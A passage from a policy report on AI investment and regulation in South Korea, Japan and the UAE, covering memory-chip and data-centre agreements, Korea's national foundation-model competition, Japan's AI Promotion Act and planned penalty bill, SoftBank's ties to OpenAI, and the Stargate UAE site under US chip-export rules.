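| SK Hynix and Microsoft | Long-term memory supply for Microsoft's data centres | None given | Described only as cooperation |
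| SK Telecom and Anthropic | Investment and cooperation on a gigawatt-scale data centre in Korea | None given | Letter of intent or memorandum |
| Samsung SDS (IT services) and Anthropic | Selling Claude to Korean businesses and training engineers to deploy it | None given | Strategic partnership |
| Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | Data centres for AI around the world | $10 billion | Investment agreement and infrastructure supply contract |

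Only the Naver package includes what the ministry calls a contract, and it is worth about 1% of the whole. Nvidia is to invest $1 billion in Naver, and Brookfield is to provide up to $9 billion. Even this money is for facilities worldwide, so some of it may not reach Korea.

SK's share is harder to account for. The Nvidia letter covers more than $500 billion, which leaves up to $250 billion for other buyers. Microsoft is the only other buyer of SK memory on the ministry's list, and its agreement has no published value. Amodei also told the summit that Anthropic had signed supply deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, but gave no details. These may be the firmest commitments of the trip, but nobody outside the companies can check their size.

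News reports made the agreements sound more settled than they are. Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, writes of "long-term agreements worth $750 billion", although the largest of them is a letter of intent. Nvidia's earlier letter to OpenAI, for $100 billion, ended as a $30 billion share purchase. A similar reduction here would still leave very large chip sales. SK Hynix already sells to Nvidia, and the new letter mostly covers an expansion of that trade.

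The data-centre parts are less certain because they start from scratch. Kim said the companies would pursue joint investment in 5 GW of data centres with 2 million graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI. Anthropic's share rests on a document that 박 (2026), in *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력*, calls a letter of intent in a photo caption and a memorandum of understanding in the text. Neither normally obliges Anthropic to rent or build anything.

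The ministry's list does not include OpenAI, although Altman attended. OpenAI already had its 2025 memory agreement, and SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, met Altman in San Francisco to discuss more memory and infrastructure, but Lee had no new OpenAI agreement to announce from the trip.

### Ulsan and the sites that exist on paper

The Ulsan data centre has made the most visible progress. When Lee returned on 21 November 2026, SK said construction was 71% complete, according to *울산 SK AI데이터센터 찾은 李* (최, 2026). *South Korea's Lee says speed is vital in AI race* (AsiaOne, 2026), another Reuters story, reports that about 900 people were working there. SK and AWS plan to start operations in the second half of 2027 and reach 103 megawatts by 2029, at a cost of 7 trillion won (about $5 billion). SK then wants to add nearly 900 megawatts.

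Lee said he hoped Ulsan would draw further investment from global AI companies. SK has much larger plans nationwide, with a first target of 5 GW and a target of 15 GW by 2035. Ulsan's first phase is about 2% of the 5 GW.

It is unclear when the 5 GW would be ready. The science ministry says SK announced an investment plan for 5 GW by 2029. *SK Telecom Pursues 15GW AI Data Center Buildout*, a company press release carried by Thailand Business News, says the 5 GW will come into operation in stages starting in 2029, so the two dates for the full 5 GW could be several years apart. The first stage of the 2 GW site planned with Nvidia is due to open earlier, in 2027, but the full 2 GW is almost twenty times the capacity that Ulsan will have after four years of work.

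The other gap is funding. If every megawatt cost as much as Ulsan's first 103, 5 GW would cost about 340 trillion won, or roughly $240 billion. This estimate is crude because the cost per megawatt depends heavily on which chips are installed and who pays for them. Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out* reports that SK Telecom's board has so far approved 750 billion won through 2030 for SK Hyper, a new subsidiary that will find sites, build substations and attract customers. That is around 0.2% of the estimate. It can pay for land and power connections, but tenants and outside investors would have to provide most of the rest. SK Telecom has also agreed with Hyosung Heavy Industries, a power equipment maker, to secure parts for the high-voltage substations that such sites need.

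The government wants most of this investment to go outside Seoul. The megaprojects would turn the central Chungcheong region, Honam in the south-west and Yeongnam in the south-east into hubs for AI and chips, and Hyundai plans to invest in an "AI valley" at Saemangeum, on the west coast. Lee presents this as a way to spread growth more evenly. Power is also easier to find outside the capital region, but workers may not be. Lee warned in Ulsan that there were already too few people to build advanced facilities.

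### Faster permits and cheaper buildings

The clearest regulatory relief for investors is a special law on AI data centres, promulgated on 9 June 2026 and taking effect on 10 March 2027. Edaily's *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 제정 본격 착수* (2026) says the law focuses on two obstacles to investment that companies had named, complex procedures and power supply.

The law lets a developer apply to the science ministry for all its permits at once and requires the authorities to decide within a time limit. It also exempts AI data centres up to a certain size outside the capital region from the grid-impact assessment, a review of whether a large new user would strain the electricity network. *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차* (강, 2026) lists both measures. Developers still need ordinary building permits.

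The exemption is valuable because data centres account for 93% of the power volume in applications for that assessment, according to 최 (2026) in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야*. The article also points out that nothing in the draft decree stops a company from obtaining a permit and then holding the site without building on it. Speculators could take the best locations before anyone with chips and customers arrives.

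Companies wanted more support. 안 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 키우려면*, covers a National Assembly forum in July at which the head of SK Telecom's AI policy institute complained that the law promises help with power and water without saying how much or for whom. He also objected to the tax treatment of colocation, in which a Korean company provides the building, electricity and cooling and a foreign technology company installs its own servers. Korean tax law treats this as renting out property, so the Korean company gets no investment tax credit. Naver's cloud business asked for faster write-offs because AI servers need replacing after two or three years. 홍 (2026), in *AIDC 세액공제, 반도체 수준으로 높여야*, reports that by December campaigners for the industry were asking for tax credits as high as those for chip factories.

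The colocation request deserves more scrutiny than it has had. It would use public money to subsidise buildings in which foreign companies own the machines and decide what runs on them. Korea would gain jobs, chip demand and hardware located in the country. This falls far short of sovereign AI in the sense of controlling compute, and the landlord of a data centre normally cannot see what its tenants train.

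In the autumn, however, ten lawmakers led by Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party introduced a bill that would require approval from a mayor or governor for large AI data centres, after consultation with residents. 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진*, traces the bill to complaints in Yeongdeungpo, a Seoul district with four data centres in operation and nine more on the way, some of them next to schools. Cloud companies say another permit would defeat the purpose of the special law. The bill would not change the oversight of AI models.

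The law came before the July agreements, so the timing does not suggest that it was a concession to the foreign labs in exchange for them. The companies lobbying in public were mostly Korean, led by those that want to be landlords, though foreign labs would also benefit as tenants.

### Korea's attempt to build its own models

In June 2025, while courting foreign investors, the government launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. The model was meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models. The government began with five teams, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. By the second round, three remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, and a fourth team, the startup Motif Technologies, had joined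 through an additional call.

The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August 2026. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry published once the other teams agreed (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). The last column below shows the teams' scores on an index of model ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

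| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

Motif had the strongest model by a wide margin but came last. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, and the ministry seems to have scaled the scores proportionally, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth about 2.5 points. Motif scored 5 points lower than SK Telecom on user ratings alone. Some critics suspected that teams had tuned their models to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

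The weighting makes sense if the aim is a model for offices and public services, and the ministry said Motif fell short on usability. It is harder to defend if the aim is to come close to the most capable models.

According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), officials put the support for the three surviving teams at about 1,000 high-performance chips for the second half of 2026, which would cost 40 billion won (nearly $30 million) a team to rent for six months. The chips are Nvidia's B200, each roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If each team has 1,000 of them and runs them at 40% of top speed for six months, it can perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This is a seventh of the AI Basic Act's threshold for the largest models, so the state's chips alone would not bring a Korean model under the duties that apply to them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI was using about 750 times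 as much compute as one such team at the end of 2025.

The teams have made progress within those limits. SK Telecom's latest model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), up from 519 billion, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32 percentage points. In *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*, 안 and 서 (2026) also quote the joint head of LG AI Research as saying small models cannot close the gap with the global leaders. Upstage is focusing on everyday use, partly through the Korean web portal Daum.

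By September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the competition would continue alongside a separate push for a frontier model. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, not by the end of 2026 as earlier planned. The frontier programme is due to start a month later with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.3 billion. It remains unclear how the competition and the frontier programme will divide the work.

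If a national model succeeds, the state could inspect it and keep it running even if an American lab withdrew, but Korea would still depend on Nvidia, whose chips the teams use for training. SK Telecom leads the national competition, owns shares in Anthropic and hopes to host Anthropic's computing, so it stands to gain whether Koreans use a domestic model or a foreign one.

### Do memory chips give Seoul bargaining power?

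Lee told Korean residents in San Francisco that he wanted other countries to think "nothing can be done without Korea". Korea has a strong case in memory chip supply. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Ko reports projections that memory shortages will last into 2027. Chey said Broadcom expected its demand to exceed supply, Anthropic regularly checked on future availability, and OpenAI had urged SK to sell to it directly. As a seller, Chey has an incentive to talk up demand, but the chief executives of all three companies attended the summit.

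The July agreements show what Korea can gain from this scarcity. Nvidia promised SK priority in the allocation of its new Vera Rubin systems, which are also scarce. Anthropic signed a document about a Korean data centre when it also needed Korean memory. Its need for memory may be connected to the agreement, although Anthropic needs data centres anyway and Korea offered one.

Samsung could gain a second source of leverage. It is in talks with Anthropic to manufacture AI chips on its most advanced process. A lab that designs its own chips needs both a factory and memory, and very few companies can offer both.

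But the bargaining power belongs mainly to two private memory makers, Samsung and SK, and they used it to get orders. They have little reason to give up revenue in exchange for something like a lab's promise to let Korean officials test its models. They also compete with each other and with Micron, so once the shortage eases, a buyer that dislikes one supplier's demands could turn to another. If Seoul blocked memory exports to force labs to accept such terms, it would hurt its own largest companies first.

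The dependence is also mutual. Before the summit, share prices had fallen by double digits from their highs, and some industry executives hoped the meeting would calm fears that the AI boom had peaked. Long-term supply agreements help ease those fears by promising sales for years ahead. They would also make it harder to threaten to withhold chips later, at least where the letter leads to a binding contract.

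The ministry's description of the six agreements mentions no safety or oversight terms. Commercial contracts may include private clauses on security or misuse, but a regulator cannot enforce a contract it is not party to. The closest thing to oversight from the trip is Anthropic's planned memorandum with the science ministry, which is separate from the investment agreements.

The state has better leverage of its own over data centres, because a foreign lab cannot run a gigawatt site without permits and electricity. The special law gives that leverage to the science ministry, which also runs the model competition and enforces the AI Basic Act. Before helping to speed up a tenant's construction, the ministry could ask how much compute the tenant used to train its models, but none of the reports on the law describes such a condition.

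## Japan's AI Promotion Act and SoftBank's ventures with OpenAI

Japan passed its AI law five months after South Korea, and the two laws differ most on safety. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a headquarters under the prime minister and lets officials investigate and advise companies, but it has no fines and does not require anyone to assess a model's risks. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add binding duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

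Nearly four months before the Act passed, SoftBank and OpenAI announced a joint venture to sell AI to Japanese companies. SoftBank is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it has a direct interest in how the Japanese government regulates OpenAI. By contrast, the Korean firms with the most to gain from foreign labs sell chips or want to rent data center space to the labs.

### What the Act requires

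The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to Cabinet Office slides from November 2025. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), has 28 articles, most of which direct the state to fund research, share computing facilities, train people and write a national plan. The definition of AI is very broad and has no category for large or risky models, so it has no equivalent of Korea's high-performance AI.

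Article 7 says that companies that develop AI products, provide them or use AI in business "must cooperate" with national and local AI measures, whereas universities and citizens need only endeavour to cooperate. The stronger wording has little effect, because the Act does not say what cooperation involves or what happens to a company that refuses.

The state's main tool for dealing with companies is Article 16. Officials collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance, advice or information, or "take other necessary measures". The article does not let them demand documents, enter an office or issue an order. The Act also does not expressly allow them to publish the names of companies that ignore advice. "Other necessary measures" might cover this, and many companies would dislike the publicity,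 but the phrase is vague.

The prime minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the national plan and coordinates the ministries. It can request materials from public bodies and, when it finds this particularly necessary, ask anyone else to cooperate.

The Act does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that discussions in the Diet indicated it would apply to them. A supplementary article requires the government to review the law as international policy and social conditions change, and the 2026 reform began from that clause.

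### Why the government chose soft law

The government did not always lean so heavily towards soft law, meaning guidelines and other rules that no court would enforce. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it preferred strong regulation in early 2024. The table of contents of a May 2024 paper by the government's AI Strategy Team includes sections on when to use hard law and on developers of high-risk AI. By November the proposal had changed. A Cabinet Office briefing paper on the bill described principles and measures specifically for promoting AI research and use.

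The government justified the Act by saying that Japan lagged in developing and using AI while many of its citizens worried about it. Two expert bodies proposed an approach in an interim report on 4 February 2025, after seven meetings and hearings with 15 researchers, companies and others. According to a government summary, the report recommended combining existing laws with guidelines that follow international principles, including those of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework that Japan launched in 2023. Under this approach, the existing law on medical devices would cover a dangerous diagnostic tool, so a new statute would not need to repeat its rules. The experts also wanted the government to keep studying regulation for future risks. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application*.

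The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the law "innovation-first". The government's own advisers later criticised it. In October 2026 a Cabinet Office working group began to review the law, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), from a small Japanese news site, summarises the anonymised minutes of its first meeting. One member thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and failed in others. Another doubted that Article 16 allows officials to ask for reports when harm is only likely, because the article refers to infringements that have already happened. A more basic objection to the 2025 approach was that industry laws mostly regulate the use of a product, so nothing governs a model while its developer is building and testing it.

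The economic argument for soft law is also unproven. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that the gaps in AI use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. This is weak evidence that the Act failed, because it was fully in force for only four months of that year, but Japan had not caught up under light regulation.

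### Two basic plans in seven months

The Act requires the cabinet to adopt a basic plan for AI. The cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025, with the stated aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reports the plan's warning that Japan had fallen behind even countries with smaller economies. A draft set a target of 50% of the population using AI, and later 80%, and sought nearly $6.4 billion in private investment, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that the draft also called for doubling the staff of Japan's AI safety institute.

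Four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, the headquarters issued the guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI that Article 13 of the Act calls for. The guidelines are voluntary for companies.

The government expected to revise the plan about once a year but published a draft revision after six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that officials had in mind models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the rising risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The second plan, dated 14 July 2026, commits the government to keep reviewing "systems and related measures, including the AI Act". It also commits the government to greatly strengthen the safety institute, which would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security.

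The second plan also has an unusually specific definition of "AI sovereignty". At each layer, from chips to applications, Japan should avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company and be able to keep operating if a supplier fails. The plan suggests managing several models at once as one method. Being able to switch suppliers costs far less than owning every layer, but it works only if another supplier is available. If Washington restricted every American frontier model at once, Japan would have to fall back on domestic or open-weight models.

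The Japanese government's own AI platform, GENAI, is meant to serve as an example. It gives 180,000 public employees access to generative AI, and under the plan the government should be able to choose among models. The government also intends to use more Japanese models in GENAI and release the software as open source so that local governments can adopt it.

*AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026), a white paper that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published in May 2026, proposes shifting the debate from how strict regulation should be to how to design trust. Neither the party nor the government settled on penalties until the autumn.

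### The bill outlined in November 2026

The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. It met on 28 October and 11 November, and its secretariat circulated an outline of the conclusions on 18 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes the five things the outline would write into law:

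- Providers of highly capable AI must take measures to keep it safe.
- They must report serious harm, and the state can demand other reports.
- The state can recommend safety measures and then order them.
- Companies face penalties if they break the reporting duty or defy an order.
- The AI safety institute gets a larger role.

The duties would cover only the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to handle all other risks, and the outline keeps the basic policy of promoting AI.

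The working group chose what it calls indirect penalties. If a lab released a model that helped people attack power companies, and had done little to prevent this, officials would first ask for a report or recommend measures. The lab would face a penalty only if it refused to comply. This gives the government a way to deal with a company that will not talk to it, but does much less to make a company careful before release, since a careless lab can wait for officials to contact it and then cooperate. One member had raised the option of punishing some violations directly where public safety is at stake, but the outline rejects direct penalties for developing or using AI.

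The law would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), reporting on a further meeting on 27 November, says the duty to prevent cyberattacks is apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The working group has not said how capable a model must be to be covered. Its background papers compare the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs with California's 10^26. One member argued that developers will need less compute over time, so coverage should also depend on what a model can do. Korea's difficulties with a threshold based only on compute support that view.

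The outline treats companies that build on someone else's model differently than Korea does. It treats the original provider as the reasonable party to take safety measures and is cautious about placing the same duties on a company that merely adds a covered model to its own product. A Japanese bank that uses ChatGPT would probably have no new duties, and the same may be true of a company that resells it. This avoids holding local firms responsible for training they had no part in, but it depends on Japan being able to enforce its law against the American firm that provides the model.

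*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the planned bill would allow fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. These figures come from a small technology site, and the government could change them before the bill reaches the Diet. Kyodo News reported in November that the government planned to publish its full reform proposal by the end of 2026, according to a summary on the Chinese site IT之家.

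Other parts of the government are still working to loosen rules. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that a separate council is looking for regulations that hold back AI and self-driving cars, and expects to make recommendations around May 2027. The two efforts can coexist because one concerns a few frontier models and the other concerns where ordinary businesses may use AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has supported both.

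### SoftBank's ventures and the American investors

SoftBank and OpenAI announced a joint venture, SB OpenAI Japan, on 3 February 2025. Each side would own half, and the venture would sell large Japanese firms a service called Cristal intelligence, which connects OpenAI's models to a customer's own data and software. SoftBank also pledged that its group companies would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products.

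SoftBank is therefore OpenAI's shareholder, distributor and customer. When SoftBank's subsidiaries spend money on OpenAI, they raise its revenue, which supports the value of SoftBank's stake. For the same reason, the $3 billion is a poor measure of demand from independent Japanese companies. The joint venture could still help these companies, particularly if it lets firms with old computer systems adopt AI that they could not have installed alone.

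SoftBank's data-centre plans give Japan a stronger claim to sovereign AI, though only in computing infrastructure. In March 2025 its telecoms company agreed to buy much of a former Sharp television-panel factory in Sakai, near Osaka, for about 100 billion yen. It aimed to open a data centre of about 150 megawatts there in 2026, roughly one and a half times the capacity that the Ulsan site in Korea is due to reach by 2029. Old panel factories suit data centres because they already have large buildings and a heavy power supply, which can save years of waiting.

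A Japanese company would own the building at Sakai and could own the servers too, so Japanese officials would have a domestic firm to question about who uses them. At Ulsan, Korean officials must deal with Amazon as a partner in the site. The chips at Sakai would still almost certainly depend on American designs, and if OpenAI became a tenant, it would still control its models from San Francisco.

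American cloud companies were investing in Japan before SoftBank's venture. In January 2024 Amazon announced it would spend 2.26 trillion yen on cloud infrastructure in Japan by 2027. In April Microsoft announced $2.9 billion over two years, and Oracle announced more than $8 billion over ten. Adding these figures would be misleading because they cover different periods and include some spending on ordinary cloud services and running costs.

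Government forecasts for AI investment are much smaller. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 cite a prediction that annual AI-related investment, such as data centres, will rise from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. At Ulsan's cost per megawatt, 1.2 trillion yen would pay for about 150 megawatts. The forecast presumably defines AI investment narrowly, but it helps explain why ministers have been keen to attract more.

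OpenAI also supplies the government. In October 2025, it and the Digital Agency, which runs shared government IT, announced that officials would be able to use OpenAI's models through the GENAI platform. The platform's design limits dependence on OpenAI, provided that officials keep other models running and do not build their procedures around a single model.

### A Japanese model with public money

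SoftBank may also help build a Japanese alternative to OpenAI's models. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the economy ministry planned to provide about 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion at the current exchange rate) over five years, starting in fiscal 2026, for a large domestic model. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, would be among the firms behind a new company to develop it. The funding would be nearly twice the 4.7 trillion won that Korea has set aside for its frontier programme, though it would be spread over five years.

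The second basic plan calls for models that can handle text, images and other kinds of data, and that companies can use to control robots and machinery. The economy ministry wants to compete in this area. Japan has many factories and industrial robots, and their operating data is not on the public internet for American labs to collect. A specialised model could be valuable even if it never matched the general ability of the leading labs' models. The plan describes aims and assigns ministries, but it sets no deadline for the model to reach a given standard, so progress will be hard to judge.

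SoftBank has much the same hedge as SK Telecom in Korea. It gains if Japanese companies choose OpenAI, and it could receive public money to develop an alternative. Its unit SB Intuitions already trains Japanese-language models. The government should ask who would own the finished model and whether other companies could run it if SoftBank changed its priorities.

### How SoftBank takes part in policy

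SoftBank's formal role in AI policymaking is smaller than its investments suggest. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists no one from the company among the AI Strategy Council members who attended the joint meeting on the interim report. Those members were mostly academics, along with a lawyer, the head of a creative agency and the president of Sakura Internet, a cloud company. The minutes of the successor panel's September 2025 meeting list experts from Sony, NEC, Sakana AI and ABEJA, but none from SoftBank. The company also has no seat on the working group that designed the new penalties.

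On 11 November 2026 the working group questioned NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad. SB Intuitions asked the state to require only the reporting it needs and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also wanted the law to apply equally to services run from abroad, since otherwise the cost of safety would fall mainly on companies in Japan.

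That last request is unexpected from an OpenAI shareholder, because equal treatment would place OpenAI under Japanese law. But it would also protect SoftBank's model unit, SB Intuitions, from cheaper foreign rivals, and here the unit argued as a domestic competitor.

Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, and backed binding incident reports and six-monthly risk reports for frontier developers only. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries. Google preferred to have no duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. The working group has not published the submissions from Sakana AI or from OpenAI, SoftBank's most important partner, so OpenAI's position on the bill is unknown.

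The November outline adopted several of the companies' requests, including protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and equal coverage of foreign services. It does not list the regular risk reports that Anthropic proposed. Companies that disagree on much else share an interest in less paperwork, so SoftBank would not have needed special influence to obtain these terms.

SoftBank has more informal than formal access to the Japanese government. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, and OpenAI's Sam Altman met Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba on the day they announced their joint venture. SoftBank was also listed among the companies interested in power projects under Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the United States, part of the two countries' 2025 trade agreement. Helping a government meet such a promise gives a company access to ministers that a seat on an expert panel would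 not.

### Whether there was a rule to weaken

Son and Altman's meeting with the prime minister on 3 February 2025 cannot have removed duties from the AI bill, because the bill no longer contained them. The Cabinet Office had already described it as a promotional measure in November 2024. The timing of the joint venture still looks suspicious, since the expert bodies recommended a light approach the day after the meeting and the bill went to the Diet without penalties before the end of the month.

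Any weakening must have happened earlier, between the May 2024 paper that considered hard law and the November briefing. The May paper still discussed rules for high-risk developers after Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had announced their investments, which counts slightly against the idea that American money persuaded the government to drop those rules. Private lobbying over the summer remains possible. The government's fear of falling behind explains the change at least as well, and Japanese companies would have benefited from a light law as much as American ones. The May paper also only discussed options, so it is much weaker evidence that the government softened the law than a draft clause later deleted by a minister would be.

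The Act therefore provides little evidence about whether investment weakens safety rules, because there were almost none to weaken. The lack of rules may have helped attract investors, but they would then have been responding to a choice Japan made for its own reasons.

The 2026 bill is a better test because SoftBank's financial ties to OpenAI had grown since the Act passed. The government still moved towards binding duties that would cover OpenAI. The working group cited the growing danger of cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour, and the duties that the EU and California already impose. A government can evidently tighten rules while depending heavily on a foreign lab and its domestic financier, at least when the threat is visible and other large markets have acted first. If the threshold rises or the penalties shrink before the vote, comparing the drafts would show what the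 lobbying had achieved.

| Check | AI Promotion Act today | Bill outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, but with no safety duty for companies | No; the government has yet to send it to the Diet |
| Covers a model on the market | The duty to cooperate covers every AI business | Probably, though the capability threshold is undecided |
| Usable sanction | None | Penalties for defying the state; reported maximum fine of 100 million yen |
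| Information | Officials can ask, and companies can decline | Compulsory reports after serious harm and on request |

The reported fine would be about 30 times the Korean maximum, but it would equal less than two hours of SoftBank's pledged spending on OpenAI. A large lab would care more about a prison term or the embarrassment of openly defying the government than about the money. Prison is a realistic threat mainly to staff in Japan, who may have had no part in the decision that broke the law.

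The current Act has already failed to make some companies provide information. The November outline reports that they did not cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, but does not name them. The bill would make such a refusal an offence, which is probably its most useful change. That alone would not give inspectors access to the evidence. They could visit a lab's Tokyo office and find only sales contracts, because its training records and safety tests were stored on servers in the United States.

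## The UAE: the Stargate data centre and the terms of US chip licences

The UAE is building one of the largest AI data-centre projects outside the United States, and an Emirati company with close ties to the state probably owns the chips that will go into it. The servers will therefore be in the UAE, whereas Japanese inspectors may find that an American lab keeps its records on servers in the United States. But the strictest rules on the Emirati site are American, and they are mainly meant to keep advanced computing away from China.

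### One gigawatt out of five

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its capacity as 5 gigawatts (GW), starting with a 1 GW data centre. That data centre is Stargate UAE, the first site outside the United States in OpenAI's Stargate programme. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

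Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, controls G42. Its subsidiaries include Khazna, which builds data centres, and Core42, a cloud company.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, names the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, although Oracle may buy some of them. Owning the chips would give G42 more control than a landlord usually has, because it could rent them to someone else if OpenAI left.

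Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. This capacity is not running yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment.

The companies have not said how many chips the buildings will hold. In May 2025 Reuters estimated, using figures from the analyst firm TrendForce, that 200 megawatts would power roughly 1,400 of the Nvidia GB300 servers planned for the site, or 100,000 chips. Each server has 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, which is consistent with the Reuters figure because each of the newer chips does the work of about two and a half H100s. At 40% of top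 speed, the buildings' chips could perform 10^26 operations, South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI, in about 11 days.

Epoch AI projects that the Stargate data centre will have 1 GW of power and 2.02 million H100-equivalents of compute in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The compute would exceed the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was probably using across all its data centres at the end of 2025. The site would have five times the power of its first two buildings but eight times their compute, presumably because the later buildings will get newer chips.

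That date now looks optimistic. Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025 and took about 18 months to finish them. Telecompaper reports that the builders are only now mobilising for the next phase. If the remaining buildings take as long, the site will reach its full gigawatt around the middle of 2028. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, so some of those buildings may be further along than outsiders can see.

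### War damage and a scattered campus

The Iran war, which began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, has put the other four gigawatts in doubt. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces released a video that included a map and presented Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

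Sources told Reuters that the campus, originally a single 26-square-kilometre site, will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, mountain sites for the most sensitive data, drone and missile interceptors, and blast-resistant concrete. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at the current site with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

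Dispersal would make the sites harder to destroy but less useful for training one very large model, because training works best when the chips are close together. It would affect serving finished models to users much less. The UAE attracted American labs because it could offer land, power and safety quickly, but the war has made safety expensive.

### How the bargain with Washington works

The United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to the UAE since October 2023. American officials worried that Chinese companies would obtain the chips through Emirati firms or use them remotely. G42 had bought Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese companies. It agreed to pull back from both around April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

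In May 2025 the US and the UAE signed a framework that would give the UAE access to American chips. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres and stop the technology from reaching China. The governments have published only summaries of the framework, and many of the best-known details come from unnamed officials and industry sources.

| Term | What the governments have published | What the press has reported |
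|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No annual figure | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 |
| Investment in the United States | American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | A dollar in America for every dollar in the UAE |
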